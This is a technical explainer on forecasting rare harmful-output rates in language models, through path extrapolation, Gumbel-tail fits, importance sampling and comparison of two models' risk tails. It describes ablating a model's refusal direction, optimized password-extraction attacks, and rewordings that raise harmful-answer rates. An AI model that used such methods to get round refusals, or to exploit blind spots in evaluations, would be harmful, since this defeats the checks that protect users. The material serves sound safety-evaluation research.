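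### Extending a path from a less safe variant

Pernice and Aranguri build their stages between two models instead of between levels of severity. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, starts from a variant of the model in which the failure is common and moves towards the model itself. At every step of a response, it mixes the two sets of token scores:

mixed score = λ × (model's score) + (1 − λ) × (variant's score).

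At λ = 0 the responses come from the unsafe variant, and at λ = 1 they come from the model under test. Pernice and Aranguri observed that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as λ rises. So they measure the rate where failures are still common, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to λ = 1.

To find where to start, they move back from λ = 0.95 in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 responses at each point, until at least half are failures. They then move forward with a larger sample at each point, up to 100 responses, and stop at the first point with no failures. The line uses only the points where the failure rate was below 50%.

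The method was tested on one model, Qwen 3 4B, using a variant with its refusal direction removed. The test started with 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and kept those that the model refused in all of 100 responses. These were divided into prompts that the model answered at least once in 100,000 responses and prompts that it never answered in that many. The method's estimates separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses.

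The test measured how well the method classified prompts, not how accurate its rates were. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged. If the method got A's estimates right but made all of B's 100 times too low, it could classify each model's prompts perfectly and still give a risk ratio 100 times too low.

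The method also outperformed importance sampling in this test, but the result doesn't show which would perform better if both were well tuned. The importance sampling used the altered model directly as its proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues had tuned to keep the weights even.

The extrapolation can fail for one model and not the other. In the poison example, suppose removing refusals makes both models answer outright much more often but leaves B's recipe stories at 50 in a million at every stage. The table shows the failures per million responses.

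| λ | A | B | B according to the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 100,050 | 100,000 |
| 0.6 | 15,800 | 10,050 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 2,500 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 60 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 51 | 1 |

A's path is straight throughout, and the line ends at the correct rate of 10 in a million. B's path looks just as straight while failures are common, then levels off near the end, where stories outnumber outright answers. With 100 responses per point, the evaluator will usually stop before λ = 0.7, miss the leveling off, and estimate a risk ratio of 0.1 instead of 5.1.

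A reader raised this objection in a comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. In the reader's example, the unsafe variant often calls the user a "numbskull" but hardly ever a "buffoon", while the tested model prefers "buffoon". The extrapolated rate of insults then leaves out the one the tested model uses more. The reader suggested limiting how much more likely the variant can make any single token, but wasn't sure the trend would stay straight. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

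A steep path can give a very noisy estimate even if it is perfectly straight. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 responses from B at each of λ = 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, and sees 10, 3 and 1 failures. The fitted line gives a failure rate of about 1 in a million at λ = 1. With two failures at the last point instead of one, it gives 28 in a million.

The evaluator could look for a bend by sampling further along the path. At λ = 0.9, the line predicts one failure in 100,000 responses from B, but there would be about six. However, 100,000 responses drawn directly from B would contain about five failures, so direct sampling alone would be enough to show that the extrapolated rate was far too low.

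## How is a tail fitted to elicitation probabilities?

Logit Path Extrapolation extends a line from a less safe variant to the model under test, while Jones and colleagues extend one from a small set of queries to a much larger set. Their method uses near misses. A single response to a query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 will probably be harmless, but the 0.01 still helps indicate how bad the worst queries might be. The highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is usually higher than among 100, and the method assumes that it keeps rising in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

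### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample. Suppose we draw many independent values from one distribution and keep only the highest. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that highest value, once shifted and rescaled, approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. The Gumbel family applies to the exponential, normal and lognormal distributions, among others. The Fréchet family applies to distributions with heavier tails, where the probability of exceeding a value falls only as a power of that value. The reverse Weibull family applies to distributions with a finite upper bound, such as the uniform.

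A single number, the shape parameter ξ, distinguishes the three families. Choose a high threshold and look only at the values above it. The probability that one of them exceeds the threshold by more than s is approximately

(1 + ξs/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. The shape parameter is positive for the Fréchet family and negative for the reverse Weibull family. For the Gumbel family it is zero, and the formula becomes e^(−s/σ), so the logarithm of the probability falls in a straight line.

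This table gives the distance above the threshold, in units of σ, that one in 10 and one in 1,000 of these values exceed.

| Shape parameter ξ | One in 10 | One in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 14.9 |

The three tails are hard to tell apart at one in 10, especially with a small sample, but differ by a factor of four at one in 1,000.

The formula is accurate only above a high enough threshold, and the theory gives no general rule for how high that is. For example, in a normal distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel family, one value in a million lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Extending a straight line through the one-in-10 and one-in-100 points gives an estimate of 6.5 standard deviations. A line through the one-in-1,000 and one-in-10,000 points gives 5.0, which is much closer, both because those points are further into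 the tail and because the line is extended less far.

### From ten queries to a forecast

The evaluator first measures the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation set, then converts it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and 0.5 has a score of 0.37. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a line extended through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.

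Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They call this the Gumbel-tail method. Their reason for choosing this family is an analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the model's average loss falls in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. Searching more queries for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar line. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

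To fit the line, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores and estimates S for each one from its rank. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score gets an estimate of 1/1,001 and the tenth highest 10/1,001. An ordinary least-squares fit then gives a and b. The score that one query in n exceeds is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that model A's highest elicitation probability is 0.001 among 100 queries and 0.01 among 1,000. For simplicity, we fit the line to these two points instead of ten. From 100 to 1,000 queries, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so it is divided by 1.5. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5 again.

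| Number of queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

So among a million queries, the evaluator should expect one that makes A fail about a quarter of the time, even though none of the first 1,000 made it fail more than 1% of the time.

This forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the highest value among the 1,000 queries were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for a million queries would be 0.09, and if it were 0.02, the forecast would be 0.49. Chance alone can cause such differences. Even if A's tail follows the line exactly, the highest value in a random set of 1,000 queries will fall outside the range from 0.005 to 0.045 about one time in five. Fitting ten points reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

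### Three measures of deployment risk

The same fitted line can answer three questions about a deployment of n queries.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The forecast for this risk is the value that one query in n exceeds. For model A, it is 0.26 at a million queries.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the evaluator uses the fitted line to find the number of queries at which the forecast reaches that threshold. For model A and a threshold of 0.5, that number is about 47 million, so the behaviour frequency is about one query in 47 million.

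Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model gives one response to each of the n queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

To forecast it, Jones and colleagues simulate deployments, taking common elicitation probabilities from the evaluation set and rare, high ones from the fitted line.

Of the three, only aggregate risk follows directly from the tail risk, which is the average elicitation probability. If A's line holds for the riskiest 1% of its queries, those queries have an average elicitation probability of about 0.005. A's tail risk is then about 50 in a million, even if A never fails on the other 99%. In a deployment of 10,000 queries, the worst query would make A fail only about 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure would be about 39%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual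 query was very dangerous.

Aggregate risk also depends less on the extrapolation than the worst of a million queries does. About half of A's tail risk in this example comes from queries ranked between one in 100 and one in 1,000, which an evaluation of 1,000 queries covers. The worst of a million queries is outside the range of that evaluation.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying each.

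For worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

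These errors are less alarming in absolute terms, averaging below 0.02. In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one fixed sentence, such as one naming the two ingredients of a toxic gas, and the models rarely had a high probability of writing it exactly. At such low probabilities, a forecast can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without changing how risky the worst query seems. But the same error would matter a great deal for aggregate risk over billions of queries.

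The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.29 with 1,000. The ten highest of 100 queries are only the top tenth, and Jones and colleagues suggest that a larger set reduces the error because it is more likely to reach the extreme tail.

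The measurements of behaviour frequency used the probability of a key word in the fixed sentence, which is higher than the probability of the whole sentence. The forecasts had an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, which fell by half when forecasts from many random evaluation sets were averaged. Much of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the set, and an evaluator who has only one set can't average it away. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

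Another experiment used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Each query was a system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a model what role to play, and the model failed if it chose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. These errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28 when no prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful. The questions were short and synthetic, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model's choices on them may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

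The researchers reported these errors for different evaluation and deployment sizes but not for each model separately, so the misuse results don't show whether the forecasts were equally accurate for all four models. They did use forecasts to choose between two models, but those models wrote the attacks and were not under test.

The deployment sets were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, because the researchers had to measure the true answer for comparison. A's forecast from 1,000 queries to a million is at the edge of that range. A day's ChatGPT traffic is more than a million times larger than a 1,000-query evaluation set. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to such scales, but nobody can check this by direct measurement.

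### Replacing the fixed sentence

A fixed sentence is only a stand-in for harmful help, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any response containing a key word for the substance as a failure. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. The highest elicitation probabilities again often followed a roughly straight line, and the average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst evaluation query gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude.

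With 100 responses per query, the lowest nonzero probability an evaluator can measure is 0.01, which leaves far less room for an error of several orders of magnitude. The much smaller error therefore doesn't mean the method works better with realistic failures. The sampling also took a lot of compute, with more than a million responses for each set of 10,000 queries.

Angell and colleagues reduced this cost by estimating each query's probability of any harmful response with importance sampling, using their steered models as proposals. They had another model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, which gave 7,725 queries. They then put a random 30% of these in an evaluation set and used it to predict the risk on the remaining 70%. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

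1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 10 of about 2,300 evaluation queries exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds τ is about 35%. Angell and colleagues found that such predictions were close to the results on held-out queries at a range of thresholds.

This is encouraging evidence for the estimated probabilities, but it doesn't test the fitted line. The calculation uses only the observed distribution, so if no evaluation query exceeds τ, the predicted chance is zero however many new queries arrive. The random split also made the held-out queries easier to predict, because each question had 25 versions and nearly every question had some in both sets. The test therefore shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of the same questions, but not whether they carry over to new questions.

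Angell and colleagues suggest that fitting the Gumbel tail to probabilities estimated with importance sampling could improve the forecasts. Any under-coverage would then affect the fitted line by lowering the scores of some of the ten riskiest queries or dropping them from the ten.

### Where the line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the errors of the Gumbel-tail method and traced them to three main causes.

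One source of error is chance variation in the ten highest scores. It affects every model in the same way, apart from the scale of the model's tail, and with ten points it makes forecasts too high on average. The usual rule assigns the highest of 1,000 queries a rarity of 1 in 1,001, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is greater. For a tail like A's, extending the line from 1,000 to 10,000 queries would give a forecast of about 0.07 on average when the true value is 0.05. This bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases.

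Curvature also causes forecast error. The line assumes an exponential tail, so the forecast is too high if the tail is lighter, as in the normal example, and too low if it is heavier. Fitting the line to more than ten queries reduces the noise but includes less extreme queries, which makes the forecast worse when the tail is curved.

The remaining cause is a kind of query that the evaluation set doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret, and specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation set contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. The forecasts had a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 orders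 of magnitude, or a factor of nearly 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested eleven models without any such construction, using real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. A model failed if it began its reply with an offensive word. They made each forecast from 44 prompts and compared it with the true worst case for several deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecasts were least accurate, the typical forecast was too low by a factor that ranged from 5 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 246 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast.

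This was a demanding test because the ten highest-scoring of 44 prompts are nearly a quarter of the set and hardly extreme. But errors persisted with larger evaluation sets. In a related test on Qwen3-0.6B, the deployment set was always ten times the size of the evaluation set. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores have an upper limit, which a straight line would exceed, though this last result didn't settle the matter. A good fit at one evaluation size doesn't guarantee a good forecast at another.

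All of these tests, like those of Jones and colleagues, drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, but real usage shifts and attackers adapt to whatever works. In the password experiment, the root-mean-square error rose from a factor of nearly 60 to about 5,000 when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common measures of overall similarity and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, because a very rare kind of query hardly affects those measures.

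Forecasters can't predict a model's responses to rare queries from its responses to common ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks far less likely. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts improved the forecasts, but the models then answered most ordinary questions with only asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error about threefold, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

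## What happens to the comparison when the two tails have different shapes?

An evaluator who fits a line to each model's riskiest queries can compare the two models at any number of queries, including numbers far larger than the evaluation used. Which model looks safer may depend on the number chosen. If B's highest elicitation probabilities start lower than A's but grow faster as queries are added, B can look safer in the evaluation but have the more dangerous worst query in deployment.

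### A ranking that reverses with scale

In the earlier forecast for model A, the highest elicitation probability was 0.001 among 100 queries and 0.01 among 1,000. Suppose that model B's is 0.00001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. B's worst query looks 100 times safer than A's in the smaller set and 10 times safer in the larger one. From the smaller set to the larger, B's −log p falls from 11.51 to 6.91, a factor of 5/3, while A's falls by a factor of 1.5. Extending both lines gives these forecasts.

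| Number of queries | A's highest elicitation probability | B's highest elicitation probability | B's divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.083 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.09 |

The curves cross where the two values of −log p are equal. At 100 queries, B's value is 5/3 times A's, and every tenfold increase in queries divides that ratio by (5/3)/1.5, or 10/9. The ratio reaches 1 after log(5/3)/log(10/9) = 4.85 tenfold increases, at about 7 million queries. At that point, each model's worst query has an elicitation probability of 0.38.

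This reversal applies to the worst query, not to the total number of failures. If the lines hold for the riskiest 1% of queries and neither model fails on the rest, A's tail risk is about 50 in a million and B's is about 9 in a million. With one response per query, each model's expected number of failures grows in proportion to the number of queries, so B's would be about a sixth of A's in a deployment of any size.

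The comparison is different for someone looking for a query that reliably makes the model fail. About one query in 47 million makes A fail more than half the time, compared with one in 32 million for B. B has about 13 times as many queries as A that cause failure more than 90% of the time, but only a sixth as many that cause it more than 1% of the time. B is therefore better if the concern is ordinary users meeting a failure by chance, but possibly worse if attackers can find and share its worst queries.

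A small evaluation can also give the wrong ratio between the tail risks. Queries rarer than one in 1,000 account for about half of A's tail risk but seven-eighths of B's. The more common queries contribute 25 in a million for A and 1.1 in a million for B, so an evaluation that included only those would make B look about 23 times safer than A, when it is about 6 times safer.

### Why the crossing is hard to detect

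The gap between A and B can shrink from 100 to 1,000 queries even if the curves never cross. They would never cross if B's −log p fell by the same factor as A's, 1.5. B's highest value among 1,000 queries would then be 0.00046, and B would look 22 times safer than A instead of 10 times. So the forecast of a crossing depends entirely on whether that highest value is 0.001 or 0.00046. Even if B follows its own line exactly, the highest value in a random set of 1,000 queries will be below 0.00046 about one time in five.

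Using more of the riskiest queries helps, but less than one might hope. The forecast score ψ(n) is linear in log n, with slope σ = −1/a in the notation of the fitted line. For A, σ is log 1.5/log 10, or 0.176. For B, it is log(5/3)/log 10, or 0.222, which is 1.26 times A's slope.

The slope also equals the average amount by which scores above a high threshold exceed it. Under the Gumbel-tail assumption, these excesses follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of k independent excesses therefore has a relative standard error of

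1/√k.

In *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021) prove the same result for large samples from a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. With ten tail points, the error is 32%. Jones and colleagues fit their line by least squares, which is no more precise than this average when the tail is exponential.

An error of a third is larger than the 26% difference between the two slopes. With ten tail points per model, the estimated slopes would be in the wrong order about 30% of the time by chance. The forecast crossing is also uncertain. Suppose the evaluator has the values at 1,000 queries and A's slope exactly right. They will expect a crossing at about 30,000 queries if their estimate of B's slope is a third too high, and no crossing if it is a third too low.

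To find how many tail points would separate the slopes, we compare their logarithms. Each has a standard error of about 1/√k, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(2/k). A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs a true difference of 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors. Setting 2.802 × √(2/k) equal to log 1.26, or 0.231, gives

k = 2 × 2.802² / 0.231² ≈ 294.

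The evaluator therefore needs about 300 tail points per model. If the tail is the riskiest 1% of queries, as when Jones and colleagues use the top ten of 1,000, each model needs about 30,000 queries. At 100 responses per query, that would be 3 million responses per model.

### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence of a reversal is Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 responses per query and less safe after that.

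This reversal depends on the number of responses per query, whereas the one between A and B depends on the number of queries. With k responses per query, the test mainly counts queries with an elicitation probability around 1/k or higher. Qwen had more queries with fairly high elicitation probabilities, but Llama had more when the count also included queries with very low ones. The tail risk is an average in which high probabilities matter most, so Qwen could still have the higher tail risk on these queries.

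After 10,000 responses per query, the final gap is ten percentage points, or about 32 of the 313 queries, which is probably too large to be explained by which queries the benchmark happens to contain. Angell and colleagues' figures for a subset of 100 queries give weaker evidence for the earlier order. After 100 responses each, 11 queries had drawn a harmful answer from Llama and 17 from Qwen, a difference that chance could easily produce. A third model tested on the full set, Phi-4, answered only two fewer queries than Llama when both chose the most probable token. After 10,000 responses, it had answered 27.1% of the queries, little more than a third of Llama's share.

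Jones and colleagues tested whether fitted tails can guide a choice between two models, but the models in their test wrote the attacks and were not being evaluated. A tester with a fixed budget wanted to find the query most likely to draw a harmful sentence, and had to choose between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the queries. The budget covered 10,000 to 90,000 queries from Haiku, or 10 to 100 times fewer from Sonnet. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries from each model.

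Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better in more settings. Where the two options' highest elicitation probabilities actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In many of the other settings, the two results were close, so a wrong choice made little difference.

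The unequal query counts make this result hard to apply to an older and a newer model. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Haiku's forecasts always extended further than Sonnet's, so this bias would tend to favour Haiku. Two models judged on the same number of queries would share more of the bias. Still, the forecasts succeeded only 79% of the time for differences above a hundredfold, so there is little reason to trust such forecasts when a newer model fails half as often as an older one.

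### How training can change the tail

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. Angell and colleagues build their unsafe variants by removing the model's refusal direction. Removing this direction barely changes a model's token scores on harmless instructions, while adding it makes the model refuse those instructions. This suggests that refusal can be partly separate from the model's other abilities.

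How a refusal layer affects the tail depends on which queries get past it. Suppose B is A with a refusal layer that stops 99 out of 100 dangerous queries, regardless of how dangerous they are. B's worst query among 100,000 is then about as bad as A's worst among 1,000, and both models have the same slope at high scores. But if the unusual wording that makes a query dangerous also hides it from the refusal layer, the layer will remove the common failures and leave the extreme ones. B's worst query will then look much less dangerous than A's in a small evaluation but almost as dangerous in a large one.

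In this second case the curves can meet but not cross, because the layer only lowers elicitation probabilities. An evaluator who fits a line to the steep part of B's curve may predict a crossing that never happens.

Refusals depend heavily on wording. When Angell and colleagues reworded one question, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. This is variation within one model, and it doesn't show how a round of training changes that model's tail.

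Training can also add a second way of failing. Suppose B follows its fitted line except on one query in 5,000, which uses a format that makes B fail half the time. These queries add 100 in a million to B's tail risk, bringing it to about 109 in a million, more than twice A's, so B fails more often than A in total as well as on its worst query. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none of them, in which case the fitted line is the same as before.

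A difference seen in an evaluation may also not last because probabilities cannot exceed 1. As the number of queries grows, the worst query's probability may approach 1 in both models, in which case the ratio of the two probabilities also approaches 1, even if the models' slopes are equal. The evaluator should therefore compare the models' values of −log p, whose ratio stays constant when the slopes are equal.

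A model's elicitation probability can also have a ceiling below one. If training makes B refuse at least 40% of the time on every query, its elicitation probability can't exceed 0.6. The fitted line can't show this, because it continues towards one. Schwarzer and Niekum suspected such a ceiling in their test with the largest evaluation set.

### Testing whether two slopes are equal

Many statistical tests for comparing the tails of two samples apply to heavy-tailed quantities and compare the tail index, which measures how slowly the probability of extreme values falls. An elicitation probability p has an upper limit, so it isn't heavy-tailed, but 1/(−log p) can be. The logarithm of 1/(−log p) is the score ψ, and under the Gumbel-tail assumption, the tail index of 1/(−log p) is the slope σ.

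Daouia and colleagues estimate the tail index of each sample and measure how far these estimates lie from a pooled one. For two models tested on independent queries, with k tail points each, their statistic becomes

Λ = k(σ̂_B − σ̂_A)² / (σ̂_A² + σ̂_B²),

where σ̂_A and σ̂_B are the estimated slopes. The evaluator rejects equal slopes at the 5% level if Λ exceeds 3.84. With ten tail points per model and estimates that happen to be exactly right, Λ is only 0.26.

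Failing to reject equal slopes is therefore weak evidence that they are equal. With ten tail points per model, the test would detect the difference between A and B only about 8% of the time, hardly more often than it would reject equal slopes if they were in fact equal. Daouia and colleagues call it crucial to test for equal indices before pooling samples, unless there are strong reasons to believe the indices are equal. *High dimensional inference for extreme value indices* (2024) points out that several applied studies have assumed equal indices without a rigorous test.

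Testing both models on the same queries can reduce the number of tail points needed. Suppose a share R of the riskiest queries for A are also among the riskiest for B. By the theorem of Daouia and colleagues, the variance of the difference between the log slopes is then about 2(1 − R)/k. If half of the riskiest queries are the same, about 150 tail points per model are enough to separate the slopes of A and B, compared with 300 if none are.

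These calculations assume that the tail points are far enough into the tail for the slope to have stopped changing. If they aren't, curvature in either model's tail can look like a difference in slope. Plotting each model's highest scores against log n can reveal this curvature. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) describes a related problem with the Hill estimator, the standard estimate of a tail index, which is biased in finite samples unless the data have a suitable zero point. It recommends shifting the data and then checking on a plot that the tail follows a power law.

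The evaluator can also test whether the slopes are equal without estimating them. *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance-Covariate Independence* (2026) proposes a permutation test, which compares the data with many randomly shuffled versions. For two models, the evaluator could measure how far each model's tail scores exceed its own threshold, then shuffle the labels A and B. If the slopes are equal, the real labels should look like any other shuffle. The evaluator still has to choose the thresholds.

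### Assuming the same slope

An evaluator with too few tail points to test the slopes could assume that they are equal. Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou, in *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, study samples whose tails are proportional, so that extreme values are more frequent in some parts of the data than in others but have the same tail index throughout. For two models, the assumption is that at high scores

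S_B(ψ) = c × S_A(ψ),

where S is the share of queries with a higher score and c is a constant. If c is 0.01, B's worst query among 100,000 is as bad as A's worst among 1,000. The refusal layer that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous queries has this effect. If nearly all of the tail risk comes from such queries, the ratio of the two tail risks is also c, and the evaluator can estimate it by counting each model's queries above a moderate threshold.

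Assuming that the two tails have equal slopes makes the comparison much more precise. Let G be the logarithm of B's −log p divided by A's, so that a positive G means that B's worst query is safer. For the original A and B, with no refusal layer, G is 0.51 at 100 queries and 0.09 at a million. If the evaluator fits separate lines to the ten riskiest of 1,000 queries, the estimate of G at a million queries has a standard error of about 0.83. Assuming equal slopes reduces this to 0.09, because an error in the common slope changes both forecasts equally and cancels out of G.

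But assuming equal slopes also rules out a crossing. The evaluator will estimate G as about 0.51 at every scale, which is 0.42 too high at a million queries. With the pooled slope of 0.194, the worst-query forecasts at 10 million queries would be 0.48 for A and 0.29 for B, when the true values are 0.40 and 0.41.

With ten tail points per model, assuming a common slope, though false, still gives about half the typical error of fitting separate lines. For these two slopes, separate lines become more accurate only above about 40 tail points per model. So an evaluator with little data may reasonably use a common slope to estimate the size of the gap, but they can't cite that estimate as evidence that B stays safer at larger scales, because that result follows from the assumption. Einmahl and colleagues also provide tests of whether proportional tails fit the data, but with few tail points these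 tests are likely to miss a difference like the one between A and B.

### Before-and-after studies of road safety

Road engineers make a similar comparison when they want to know whether changing a junction has made it safer. Zheng and Sayed write in *Application of Extreme Value Theory for Before-After Road Safety Analysis* that crash records have known problems with quality and quantity, so researchers increasingly study traffic conflicts, or near-misses, before and after the change. They fit a tail to the conflict data and extend it to the point of collision.

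Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues (2023), in *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval Road Safety Intervention*, studied a change to traffic lights that gives pedestrians a five-second start before cars may turn left. They had data from eight North American intersections with the change and seven without it. They measured the time between one road user leaving the point where two road users' paths crossed and the other reaching it. A time of zero is a collision. They negated the times so that near-misses became the largest values, then modelled the values above a high threshold.

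Their model keeps the shape parameter ξ fixed and lets the scale change:

σ_t = exp(β₀ + β₁t),

where t is 0 before the change and 1 after it. For the scores ψ, this would allow two models to have different slopes, so their curves could cross. The slopes of A and B correspond to a β₁ of 0.23. A positive value would suggest that B is worse, although its worst query is safer below 7 million queries. An evaluator comparing models would therefore also need to know how often each one exceeds the threshold.

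Other road studies have allowed for a change in shape. Hewett and colleagues describe an earlier study of two intersections in Vancouver whose model let both the scale and the shape parameter depend on the treatment. Zheng, Sayed and Tageldin's *Before-after safety analysis using extreme value theory* (2018) reported an apparent change in the fitted distribution's shape after engineers extended a left-turn lane. Letting the shape differ between the two AI models removes a possible source of bias, but the evaluator must then estimate one more uncertain number for each model.

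Untreated intersections help researchers separate the effect of the treatment from changes in traffic or season. The closest equivalent for language models is to rerun the older model alongside the newer one, with the same judge and a fresh sample of queries. If the older model's results have changed since its original evaluation, something other than the model caused the change.

Near-misses also tend to cluster, for example at busy times of day, and Hewett and colleagues warn that ignoring this will probably make confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy is to keep only the most extreme value in each cluster. Reworded versions of the same question can form clusters too. If an evaluator has 300 tail points in groups of five rewordings, keeping the riskiest query from each group leaves 60. That is enough to estimate each slope to within about 13%, but too few to reliably tell A's slope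 from B's.

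## Do milder behaviours predict severe ones equally well in both models?

Evaluators of AI models often can't measure mild and severe behaviours on one scale, the way road engineers can with near-misses and collisions. Ranking two models by a precursor (a milder behaviour that is common enough to count) may give the wrong order, because the precursor may lead to a severe failure more often in one model than in the other.

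### The precursor link

For any one model,

P(severe failure) = P(precursor) × P(severe failure | precursor) + P(severe failure without a precursor).

Here P(severe failure | precursor) is the precursor link. In this example, neither model ever fails severely without a precursor.

| | A | B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Precursor link | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
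| Severe failure rate | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 2 |

The measured behaviour is ten times rarer in B than in A, but severe failures are twice as common. An evaluator who applied A's link to B would estimate one severe failure in 100 million responses, which is 20 times too low. B is safer than A only if its link is less than ten times A's. The next section covers tipping-point analysis, which evaluators can use to judge how plausible a tenfold increase in the link is.

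Severe failures without a precursor weaken the connection further. Suppose each model also has 9 of these per 10 million responses. The totals are then 10 per 10 million for A and 11 for B. Even if B's precursors led to severe failures at the same rate as A's, B's total would be 9.1, so a tenfold fall in precursors would reduce the severe risk by only 9%.

### Measuring the link in a new model

Measuring B's link would remedy this, but it would take as many responses as counting B's severe failures directly. To know the link to within about 10%, the evaluator needs about 100 severe failures. At a link of 1 in 500, that means collecting 50,000 precursors, which takes 500 million responses at B's precursor rate.

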